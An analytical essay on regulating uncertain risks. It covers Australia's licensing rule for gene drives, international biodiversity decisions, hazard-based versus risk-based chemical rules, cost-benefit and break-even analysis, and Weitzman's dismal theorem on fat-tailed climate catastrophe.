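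Australia's rule is particularly useful to study because the government published its reasoning, including its replies to people who wanted a weaker rule or a much stronger one. Until 2019, most gene-drive work in plants and animals counted as a "notifiable low risk dealing". The institution's biosafety committee assessed the work, and the institution reported it to the national Gene Technology Regulator once a year. A working drive already counted as an "advantage" to the organism under the rules, so even laboratory mice carrying one were excluded from the lowest containment level.

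On 8 October 2019 the regulator began to require a licence for all contained work with functional gene drives. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Guidance for IBCs* (2019) gave existing projects a year to get a licence or destroy the organisms. The rule also covers viruses that could create a drive in an organism they infect, but not organisms that lack part of the drive, because an incomplete drive does not spread.

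The licence requirement moved gene drives into a small category of work from a very large one, notifiable low-risk work. That larger category had accounted for more than 97 percent of all authorisations for work with modified organisms over the previous five years. The Australian Department of Health's *Technical Review of the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2018), the impact statement for the change, counted 4,105 notified projects and only 119 current licences of the kind that gene-drive laboratories would need.

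The regulator wanted to keep "a watching brief" on a new field, and licences would let it set precautions for each project while it gathered information. It did not claim to have found that gene drives were dangerous. It was also willing to loosen the rules when it thought it understood the risk. The same package of amendments removed one form of gene editing from regulation. In that technique, an enzyme cuts the DNA and the cell repairs it without a template, so the results are no different from natural mutations.

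One gene-drive researcher asked for an exemption for drives with built-in safeguards. Some of these drives target a synthetic DNA sequence that exists only in a laboratory's colony, so they would have nothing to cut in a wild animal. Others, called split drives, have their components on different chromosomes so that offspring do not inherit them together. The researcher suggested that requiring only notification for these designs would be enough, and would give laboratories a reason to use them.

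The regulator refused, mainly because an exemption would have to list the features that made a drive safe. Safeguards were still at an early stage, so a list could soon be out of date. Changing it would also be slow. The discussion paper for this review came out in October 2016, and the licence rule took effect three years later. During a similar delay, a drive with a discredited safeguard could still escape close scrutiny. The regulator added that more technical detail would make it harder for researchers to know which rules applied to them, and that many research organisations supported the simpler version.

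This reasoning is persuasive because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. An outdated exemption could allow work on a dangerous drive after only a notification, while an unnecessary licence requirement gives a careful laboratory some extra paperwork. The researcher's point about incentives still partly holds. The regulator considers safeguards when it decides how much physical containment a project needs, provided there is evidence that they work. A laboratory with a good split drive still has to apply, but may be able to use a simpler facility.

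Several community groups and individuals wanted a ban on all gene-drive work, even in sealed laboratories, because of "potentially catastrophic ecological risks". The regulator replied that it had no power to impose one. Case-by-case licensing is the highest tier of control in the Gene Technology Act, and only Parliament, not a technical review, could change the Act. The regulator's reply did not address the argument about catastrophic risks.

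The impact statement also called the rule an interim measure, to be reassessed at the next technical review in light of experience. A separate policy review was considering whether the law should treat gene drives differently, especially when they are released into the environment. Calling the rule interim was reasonable, since it was justified mainly by ignorance, which research should reduce. But the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *National Gene Drive Policy Guide* (2025) confirms that all work with engineered gene drives still needed a licence more than six years later.

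### The price of a licence

The regulator estimated that a notification cost an institution an average of A$313 in administration and a licence cost A$5,366. It knew of two gene-drive projects, so requiring licences instead of notifications would add A$10,106 in total. Renewing both licences after five years would cost about the same again. No organisation supplied its own figures, and the regulator said it could not predict how many projects there would be in future.

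The statement concludes that greater clarity, better management of risks and public confidence outweigh the costs, but it doesn't quantify any of these benefits. It gives no probability of escape and no estimate of the damage a drive might do. The extra cost was so low that precise figures were hardly necessary. If an escaped drive would do $100 million of damage, the first two licences would repay their extra cost by reducing the chance of an escape by about one in ten thousand.

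That argument depends on the hazard triggering a licence requirement rather than a ban. A ban would have forfeited the benefits of the research, which could be large if a drive stopped mosquitoes from carrying malaria. The argument also depends on there being few projects. If hundreds of laboratories took up gene drives, the regulator would have to read hundreds of applications, and the delays could become a greater burden than the paperwork.

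### Benefits outside the decision

Australian licensing does not weigh benefits. The Gene Technology Act exists to protect people and the environment by identifying and managing risks. A national review in 2018 recommended against making benefits part of the regulator's decisions "at this time". The regulator can therefore consider whether a licence condition would make an experiment safe enough, but not whether the experiment is important enough to justify a little more risk.

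Leaving out benefits matters little for laboratory work, because good containment usually reduces the risk without giving up the knowledge. It would matter much more for a release. Suppose that a drive would probably eliminate an invasive rodent from an island and save several native birds, but had a small chance of reaching the rodent's home range on another continent. A regulator who considers only the risk could not take into account the benefit to the birds or the harm from leaving things as they are.

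The 2025 guide states that any proposed release should have a clear public good objective, such as pest control, public health or the conservation of a species. Applicants are supposed to consult widely, set out the likely benefits and compare them with the alternatives. But the guide also states that it adds no regulatory requirements, and the Gene Technology Regulator still bases its decision on risk. Other federal, state and territory agencies may have to approve a release under their own laws, and some of them may consider more than risk. Nobody had yet applied to release a gene-drive organism in Australia when the government published the guide, so the arrangement was untested.

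### The case for proportionate containment

Beech and Fuchs work for Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops gene-drive mosquitoes, so they have an interest in workable rules. They argue that containment should depend on the organism, the laboratory and the scale of research, and that precautions should be proportionate to the "actual hazards". Their example shows that by "hazards" they mean risks, since an organism that could not survive outside the laboratory, because of the climate or a lack of suitable food, may need simpler controls than one that could.

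The spread model supports them on this point. A drive multiplies only when its carriers mate with wild relatives. A tropical mosquito that escapes into a northern European winter will die without finding a mate, whereas an escaped fruit fly may find one on a nearby compost heap. Even if their drives were equally effective, the two insects could have very different chances of becoming established. Biologists can estimate that difference from temperature, range and breeding behaviour, without forecasting what would happen to an ecosystem after the whole population changed.

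Excessive containment can hinder research as well as raise building costs. High-security laboratories are scarce, and if every drive had to be kept in one, researchers might abandon useful projects or move them to countries with weaker rules. Uniform rules also require the same containment even when a laboratory chooses a species that cannot survive locally.

This is a good argument against a fixed level that no evidence can change. It is weaker against a default like Germany's, as Beech and Fuchs seem to recognise when they note that the authority can revise the initial classification for each project. A laboratory with a tropical mosquito can make its case and may receive a lower level. The remaining disagreement is about who has to make the case. Under the German rule, the laboratory stays at level 3 until the authority agrees to lower it. Leaving the laboratory to make the case seems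 right, because it knows its insects and its building better than the authority does.

### From the laboratory to the wild

Release is harder to assess for risk. European regulators normally approve modified organisms in steps, with a small field trial supplying the evidence for a larger one. This works when a small trial limits exposure, but a gene drive can spread beyond the trial. Westra and colleagues suggested testing a drive where the species has no wild relatives, or testing the altered trait without the part that copies itself. These tests would provide some evidence, but they would not show how the ecosystem responds when an entire population has changed. Westra and colleagues also reported that a 2015 workshop in Washington had concluded that biologists understood few if any species well enough to predict such effects.

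The main international rules come from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. In decision 14/19, adopted in November 2018, its members called on governments to take a precautionary approach to gene drives because of the uncertainties. Under the decision, governments should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a scientifically sound assessment of the individual case and with measures in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, they should also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

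Both sides claimed some satisfaction. Grens reported in *The Scientist* that some observers took the decision as permission to pursue releases, while others thought it restrictive. The decision did not ban releases, and phrases such as "where appropriate" leave governments considerable discretion. But it puts assessment before release, which is the procedural half of strong precaution. The campaign site GMWatch (2018) carried a prediction that the treaty's planned guidance on risk assessment would take years to write and might further slow releases in the meantime.

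The guidance took six years. On 30 October 2024, in Cali, Colombia, the parties to the treaty's biosafety protocol adopted decision CP-11/7, which welcomed voluntary guidance for assessing gene drives case by case. Governments that prefer their own methods can keep them. The text of the decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), invites governments to use the guidance and report how useful they find it. It also calls on them to consider the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples when they make decisions.

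Developers welcomed the agreement. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) called it a turning point and predicted that the guidance would help national authorities and researchers. Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours stricter controls, had wanted an independent review of the guidance and new guidance on modified fish. An independent review would have been sensible, because countries with little experience of gene drives may rely heavily on the guidance. The user reports requested in the decision are a partial substitute, but they cannot draw on actual releases until somebody attempts one.

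Negotiations on further guidance then stalled. *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* (Lim, 2025) reports that a small minority of countries blocked the guidance at a meeting of the treaty's scientific advisory body in Panama in October 2025. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that, in the same month, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature rejected a moratorium on the genetic engineering of wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology, the broader field that includes gene drives. Supporters of the research took the vote as an endorsement of case-by-case assessment.

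The arguments continued at preparatory talks in August 2026. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* reports that delegates repeatedly supported science-based assessment of individual cases but disagreed over precaution and over how closely the treaty should monitor new technologies. Third World Network complained about unverified claims of benefits and reported that much of the draft on synthetic biology was still in brackets, which mark text that countries have not agreed on. One bracketed passage in the draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity left open whether countries would adopt a plan for sharing skills and technology or merely take note of it. A negotiating draft from the Convention on risk assessment proposed more voluntary guidance, this time for modified fish and microorganisms.

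The countries met in Yerevan, Armenia, that October and approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms among them, but gives no details of either and does not mention a moratorium on gene drives.

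## The case for risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis

Supporters of risk-based rules want regulators to estimate how much harm a restriction would prevent, and what people would lose by it, before imposing it. Australia's regulator could require licences for gene-drive work without estimating the chance of an escape, because each licence cost only a few thousand dollars. But other restrictions cost hundreds of millions, and spending money to remove trivial dangers leaves less for serious ones.

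### From a hazard to a number

Most agencies follow four steps that the US National Research Council set out in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The first is hazard identification, which establishes whether a substance can cause a particular harm and is the only step a hazard trigger requires. Assessors use studies of people who worked with the substance, animal tests and evidence about how it acts inside cells.

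In the dose-response step, assessors estimate how the harm grows with the dose. If toxicologists think an effect has a threshold, they look for the highest dose that did animals no harm and divide it by a safety factor. The usual factor is 100, which allows tenfold for people being more sensitive than animals and another tenfold for differences between people. If rabbits tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable daily intake for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. For a substance without a threshold, assessors extend a line from the doses studied down to zero, as the WHO did for benzene.

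Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people take in, including those who take in far more than average. Risk characterisation then combines the dose-response and exposure results into an estimate of harm, such as the number of extra deaths, along with its uncertainty.

### From a number to a decision

Cost-benefit analysis starts with a baseline, which is what would happen without a new rule. Analysts then choose several options, including mild ones, and predict how each would change the baseline. They put money values on the changes, reduce the value of those far in the future, and subtract costs from benefits.

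Suppose a chemical exposes 2 million people to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. The expected toll is 20 deaths, valued at $13 million each, or $260 million in total. The regulator could ban the chemical, at a cost of $400 million, or require a control, such as better ventilation, that costs $50 million and removes 80 percent of the risk.

| Option | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
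|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 20 | $260 million | $400 million | −$140 million |
| Control | 16 | $208 million | $50 million | $158 million |

The $13 million is close to the values US agencies have used in recent years. Economists derive such figures largely from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If workers typically want $1,300 more a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them together receive $13 million for one expected death. In the example, this figure implies that each of the 2 million people would pay $130 to eliminate the risk.

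The control easily passes the cost-benefit test, but the ban fails it. Going from the control to the ban would cost another $350 million to prevent the last four deaths, or $87.5 million each. The same money could prevent about 27 deaths if a regulator found other measures that cost $13 million per death prevented. Companies spared the ban might not spend their savings that way, but the comparison shows that preferring bans can mean saving fewer lives.

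A regulator who knew the risk only roughly could still choose correctly between the ban and the control. The ban's benefits would exceed its costs if the true risk were above about 1 in 65,000, which is well within the range of assessors' errors. But the control would still have the larger net benefit until the risk reached about 1 in 15,000, nearly seven times the original estimate. Under a rule that went straight from hazard to ban, the regulator would never have considered the control.

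### Inconsistent bans and crude classes

Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk researcher at King's College London, argued in *Risk versus Hazard* (2011) that governments apply hazard rules inconsistently. Doe and colleagues summarize his argument as saying that countries use hazard-based laws to ban chemicals that don't matter to their economies and risk-based laws to keep the ones that do. EU law fits this pattern in keeping benzene out of most consumer mixtures but exempting petrol.

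Exempting petrol is defensible, and a cost-benefit analysis would probably have recommended it. Löfstedt's complaint applies more strongly to how governments make such exceptions. A legislature that exempts a product from a hazard rule need not publish an estimate of the harm it has accepted, or explain why another product with less exposure gets no exemption. Under a risk-based law, a government that wants to keep a chemical can still understate exposure to it, but critics then have an estimate to challenge.

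Doe and colleagues object to yes-or-no hazard classes because such classes ignore potency. They point out that the EU already has a finer scheme for carcinogens. An expert group sorted carcinogens by the daily dose that gives tumours to a quarter of test animals. A dose below 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight means high potency, 1 to 100 means medium, and above 100 means low. Assessors can then move a substance up or down, for example if it damages genes or if its effect in rats could not occur in people. EU officials have a similar scheme for reproductive toxicants, whose potency varies about a millionfold. They use both schemes only to set concentration limits for mixtures, but Doe and colleagues want potency to count in the classification itself.

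When a ban depends on one yes-or-no finding, each side gathers evidence for the answer it wants. Doe and colleagues call this a "quasi-forensic exercise". One of them works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, but the EU's own experts developed the potency bands, and the proposal to use them more widely is sensible.

The argument from potency supports risk assessment less than it seems to. A rule that banned only high-potency carcinogens would still be hazard-based, because it would need no estimate of exposure. Potency also presupposes a dose, and the number of gene-drive organisms released hardly affects the eventual outcome. Even with chemicals, assessors may know that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. Doe and colleagues cite the conclusion of EFSA's scientific committee that hormone disruptors have thresholds, so assessors can treat them like other chemicals. EFSA later cut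 its safe intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000.

### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Many newspaper readers concluded that one of the two agencies had to be wrong.

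IARC identifies hazards. As Doe and colleagues explain, its categories describe the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer at some dose, and "probably" has no numerical meaning. IARC made this clearer in 2019, when it changed the name of its programme from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards". EFSA had to advise on whether farmers could keep using glyphosate, so it also had to consider doses and exposure. IARC is part of the WHO, which also runs an expert panel with the UN's food agency. In 2016 that panel found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. IARC and the panel could both have been right, because a substance may cause cancer at high doses and have practically no effect at the levels found in bread.

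IARC and EFSA disagreed partly because they asked different questions, but EFSA also rejected the finding of hazard. IARC used only published or publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and had unpublished studies from manufacturers. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same animal tests differently. If EU authorities had agreed with IARC and put glyphosate in category 1B, the pesticide law would have ruled out approval in nearly all circumstances. Instead, the EU renewed glyphosate's approval until 2033. The future of a major product therefore depended on how experts interpreted tumours in mice, which is the kind of all-or-nothing contest that Doe and colleagues complain about.

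### Forgone benefits are harms too

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office for reviewing regulations from 2009 to 2012, made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Strong precaution requires regulators to stop anything that could do serious harm until someone proves it safe, but stopping it could also do serious harm. Delaying a medicine can kill patients, and banning a pesticide can spoil harvests or push farmers towards a worse one. Taken literally, the principle therefore forbids regulators from either acting or doing nothing. Sunstein thought it seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers, often new and vivid ones, and overlook the dangers of going without a technology.

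Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power, for example, lowered the chance of a reactor accident, but Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that it was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and polluted the air. Anyone who considered only accidents would have missed these deaths. In the worked example above, if manufacturers replaced the banned chemical with one that caused eight deaths, the ban would prevent 12 deaths instead of 20, and its benefit would fall to $156 million.

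This objection shows that a regulator cannot decide what to do just by being careful, without comparing the dangers on each side. But it does not refute hazard rules that name their targets. The EU's criteria for very persistent chemicals are not self-contradictory, because legislators have already decided which danger to guard against. They may have decided badly, and a cost-benefit analysis could help show that. The objection also does not refute the weak version of precaution in the Rio Declaration, since that version requires measures to be cost-effective.

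A mistaken restriction is also usually easier to reverse than an unbounded harm. Sunstein accepts part of this point and would let regulators plan for the worst case, an approach known as maximin, for some potential catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

### When the probability is missing

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis have their own method for missing probabilities, called break-even analysis. Instead of estimating how likely a harm is, the analyst works out how likely it would have to be for the rule to pay:

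break-even probability = cost of the rule ÷ (size of the harm × share of it that the rule prevents)

The earlier calculation about Australian gene-drive licences used this method. The US Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. The table applies it to a rule that costs $50 million a year and prevents 80 percent of the harm.

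| Size of the harm | Annual probability at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 160 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 16,000 |
| 8 billion deaths at $13 million each | 1 in 1.7 billion |

Break-even analysis is most useful in cases like the top row, because it replaces the need for a precise probability with a yes-or-no question that experts can often answer. Engineers may not know whether a plant will have a disaster once in 500 years or once in 5,000, but they can agree that both are rarer than once in 160 years, so the rule costs too much. If they thought the interval was somewhere between 20 and 80 years, they could agree that the rule was worth having.

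Break-even analysis fails in the bottom row. No evidence could show whether the annual probability of a new kind of catastrophe is above or below one in 1.7 billion, so almost any rule would appear to pass, including rules against far-fetched dangers. If the possible loss has no upper limit, the break-even probability can shrink towards zero. The $13 million figure is also unreliable at this scale, because it comes from workers' choices about small risks to themselves, not from choices about the survival of humanity. Analysts must also know how much of the harm the rule would prevent, which can be as uncertain as the probability.

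### Harms that drop out of the sum

Critics of cost-benefit analysis have long argued that decision-makers who use it tend to ignore harms without a dollar value. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave them an example in January 2026. In a rule that weakened pollution limits for power-plant turbines, it stopped assigning a dollar value to the health damage from fine particles and ozone. It still counted the costs to industry in dollars, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The agency said that the estimates were too uncertain and that its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

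An EPA spokeswoman said that the agency still considers health effects but doesn't put a dollar value on them. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told GBH that benefits without a dollar value are easier to ignore. EPA's later *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), on looser rules for oil and gas sites, supports his point. It gives the gain in economic surplus in millions of dollars in one summary table and the increase in emissions in another, and readers can't subtract one from the other.

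Effects left out of a cost-benefit analysis can reverse its result. EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants also changes how much soot and ozone people breathe. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the forgone health benefits alone were more than double EPA's estimate of the savings.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can fairly reply that EPA is failing to carry it out. Some of the sharpest criticism of the agency has come from their own side. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for valuing risks to life, told Newsday that counting expected lives saved as zero was "unprecedented". Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told GBH that a sophisticated analysis has to try to put money values on both costs and benefits, although the courts have not required any particular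 method.

Despite the uncertainty, EPA could have published a break-even figure and let readers judge whether the rule was likely to reach it. At $13 million per death, a rule costing $1 billion a year breaks even if it prevents 77 deaths a year. The agency had previously credited cleaner air with saving more than 230,000 lives annually.

This reply explains why the method was not to blame for EPA's decision, but it offers little reassurance about new technologies. Researchers have studied fine particles for decades, including by following the health of people in cleaner and dirtier cities. If officials can leave out such a well-documented harm because the estimates are uncertain, they will find it even easier to leave out one that has never happened.

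Cost-benefit analysis can leave out the main purpose of a rule. Leiserson, in *Reforming regulation* (2026), accepts it for many environmental rules but objects to it for taxes and benefits, where it counts a payment from one party to another as zero. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax-avoidance strategy and expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the next administration moved to reverse one part of these measures, it counted $163 million in lower compliance costs and no other material economic effect.

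### Whoever supplies the estimates

Risk-based rules also give influence to the people who produce the numbers. Manufacturers pay for most of the toxicity tests on their own products, and they know more than anyone else about what a restriction would cost them. In 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a widely cited 2000 review that had found glyphosate safe, partly because of evidence that employees of Monsanto, which made glyphosate, had helped to write it without credit. In a 2000 study, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared US agencies' forecasts of what rules would cost with the actual costs, and found that the agencies had overestimated the total more often than they had underestimated it.

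Governments can influence the numbers too. Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst in the White House review office, writes in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that presidents almost always got their way when the analysis conflicted with what they wanted. Hazard classification also attracts lobbying, as the fight over glyphosate showed. But a risk estimate combines many more assumptions than a classification, and outsiders may need the manufacturer's data to check them.

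### American guidance at the end of 2026

The main US instructions for cost-benefit analysis are in Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, first issued in September 2003. It recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't quantify an important effect. OMB published a major revision in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so the following month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and the 2003 version still applies. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited reviewers of the 2023 draft, regards the 2003 circular as a durable framework but thinks research had advanced enough to justify a substantial update.

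The choice of version can decide whether a rule passes. The 2003 circular has agencies discount future effects at both 3 and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 revision generally used 2 percent. Suppose that the 16 deaths prevented by the $50 million control were cancer deaths that would have occurred 30 years later. Their value today would be:

- at 2 percent: $115 million
- at 3 percent: $86 million
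- at 7 percent: $27 million

The control passes the cost-benefit test at discount rates of 2 and 3 percent but fails at 7 percent. Discounting matters even more for harms that take generations to develop, such as those from very persistent chemicals.

Other instructions now compete with the circular. The January 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, with savings that more than offset the new rule's cost. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours deregulation, objects that this requirement in effect replaces the cost-benefit test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. That comparison includes the $50 million cost of the control in the example but not the 16 deaths it prevents.

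An October 2025 White House memo cut the review period for deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for some repeals. It also listed benefits of deregulation that agencies do not have to quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". Shapiro expects future presidents who favour regulation to see little reason to demand detailed analysis of their own rules, and concludes that cost-benefit analysis will survive only if someone outside the executive branch does it.

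## Whether expected value survives fat tails

Suppose that every accident of some kind causes a loss of at least 1 unit, and that the chance of a loss above x units is x^(−a). The higher a is, the rarer large losses are. When a is 2, one accident in 10,000 costs more than 100 units. When a is 0.8, one in 40 does. Suppose also that no loss can exceed a cap, M, because beyond that point there is nothing left to lose. The average loss is then:

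1 + (1 − M^(1 − a)) ÷ (a − 1)

| Value of a | Cap of a thousand | Cap of a million | Cap of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 75 | 311 |

As the cap rises, the average levels off if a is above 1 but keeps growing if a is 1 or less. A rule that prevented these accidents at a cost of 50 units each would cost more than it saved at every cap in the top row. In the bottom row, it would cost three times what it saved with a cap of a thousand, but save six times what it cost with a cap of a billion.

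Past accidents would not reveal the cap. Even when a is 0.8, only one accident in 63,000 causes a loss of more than a million units, so a record of a thousand accidents has less than a 2 percent chance of including one. Analysts could study that record and still not know whether to use an expected loss of 75 or 311 units.

### From a bell curve to an infinite price

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate policy has the same problem as the bottom row. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, is more surprising than the example above because it derives a fat tail from uncertainty about how spread out an ordinary bell curve is, rather than assuming one.

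The derivation starts with a standard formula for the benefit, or utility, that people get from consumption, C:

U(C) = C^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η)

η (eta) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value. Marginal utility, the benefit of one extra unit of consumption, is C^(−η), where C is consumption. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen by 90%. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without limit.

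Set today's consumption at 1, and let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change. Let y be the natural logarithm of C, which measures growth over the period. Marginal utility in the future is then e^(−ηy). Leaving aside impatience, its average is the amount that people today should be willing to give up for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. If y follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation s, that price is:

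e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

Suppose that η is 2 and μ is 1, so that consumption typically grows 2.7-fold. The price is then 0.22 if s is 0.5, 1 if s is 1, about 400 if s is 2, and nearly 9 million if s is 3. It is always finite, but it rises extremely fast with s.

Nobody knows s, so economists have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. Weitzman assumes that before seeing any data they give each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k), where k reflects how much they already know. This form has the advantage that the conclusions do not depend on the units of measurement. After n observations, the weight on very large values of s shrinks in proportion to s^(−(n + k)). Averaging the bell curves for all possible values of s produces a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to:

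(1 + (y − μ)² ÷ (nv))^(−(n + k)/2)

Here v is the variance in the data. The curve looks almost like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails fall only as a power of y, while a bell curve's tails fall faster than exponentially. Economists usually call a tail fat if it falls this slowly.

The average price now depends on whether marginal utility grows faster than probability density shrinks as y falls. With η at 2 and n + k at 10, moving from y = −20 to y = −40 divides the probability density by about a thousand and multiplies marginal utility by about 200 million billion, and the average is infinite. Further observations raise the power at which the tail falls, but marginal utility grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces any power, so no finite amount of data makes the average finite.

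The theorem holds for nearly any distribution whose scale is unknown, not just the bell curve. This includes distributions that would rule out unbounded losses if economists knew the scale.

### The value of a civilisation

When y is −20, people live on two billionths of today's consumption. They would have starved long before that, so the infinity comes from outcomes that have no practical meaning. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies. He derives it from λ (lambda), the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. For one person, studies of the value of a statistical life suggest a λ of about 100 times annual consumption. For humanity, he means something more like "the value of statistical civilization as we know it", and he does not claim to know how large that is.

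Stated precisely, the theorem is that for any fixed amount of data and prior knowledge, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption rises above every limit as λ increases. With η at 2, the share of consumption that society should pay to remove a probability p of extinction is:

λp ÷ (1 + λp)

| λ | Minimum consumption, compared with today | Payment to remove a 1-in-200 chance of extinction |
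|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% of consumption |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83 percent figure, and the other two follow from his equations. Only the product of λ and p matters, so a tenfold error in the value of civilisation has the same effect as a tenfold error in the probability of its end.

The theorem assumes that people maximise expected utility and that their relative risk aversion does not approach zero as they become poorer (it must exceed 1 in the version with a minimum level of consumption). It also assumes that they know too little in advance to rule out very large values of s. Finally, the damage must be able to reach nearly everything they consume, which excludes most of the risks that regulators deal with. For example, a solvent that poisons some workers in one industry cannot reduce the world's consumption to almost nothing.

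The amount of data matters too, once λ is fixed. Suppose that average growth is zero, the observed standard deviation is 0.5 and η is 2. With ten observations and no prior knowledge, marginal utility starts to rise faster than probability falls when consumption drops below about 1 percent of today's level. With a hundred observations, this happens only below a billionth of a trillionth of today's level, which is far under any sensible minimum. The theorem is therefore a practical problem only when there are few observations relative to the stakes. Scientists have no data on how societies cope with 10°C of warming, though they have plenty on the climate itself.

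### How fat the tail has to be

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in the same year with *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution was important but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), showed that the theorem's result requires both a very fat tail and unbounded marginal utility.

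His argument uses the power law from the start of this section, in which the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its normal level is c^a. Expected marginal utility is then finite whenever a is greater than η. To estimate a, Nordhaus measured ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for declines of more than roughly 15 percent, and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. Both are above 2, so expected marginal utility is finite with Weitzman's value of η.

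The margin is thin for the worst collapses, where the standard error is 0.75. Nordhaus also warned that his overlapping periods make the standard errors too small, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. His estimates appear to describe the cumulative probability, so they may not fit the formula in his draft, which treats a as the exponent of the density and leaves a wider margin because the problem arises only if η exceeds a + 1. More importantly, these countries collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid, so their history may be a poor guide to a collapse that affects every country at once.

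Nordhaus also tried to put an upper bound on the warming itself. Using 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core, he estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. But this bound does not limit the harm that warming could do. Nordhaus's model, extrapolated to 10°C, puts the loss at 19 percent of output, although he never meant it to be used for such high temperatures. A simple formula that the economist Robert Pindyck used in his own reply to the theorem puts the loss of consumption at 91 percent, and no observation can settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

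The shape of the tail is just as hard to establish. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted two probability curves to the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The curves agree in the range scientists know most about, where both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. But the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4 percent chance of at least 10°C, while the bell curve gives less than one in a million, about 20,000 times lower.

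The choice between a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve also changes how much it is worth paying to remove the risk. Weitzman valued a statistical life at about 200 years of average American income and assumed, for the sake of argument, that 10°C of warming would kill all of humanity. If greenhouse gases stabilised at the equivalent of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, his fat-tailed curve gives a 1.9 percent chance of that much warming, and removing that chance would be worth nearly four years' income per person. His thin-tailed curve gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000, and removing it would be worth less than a day's income per person.

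### Bounded utility removes the infinity

The assumption that marginal utility is unbounded is much easier to attack. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that could reduce consumption to zero but that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard utility formula, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nobody would accept that advice, so the formula must be wrong when consumption is near zero.

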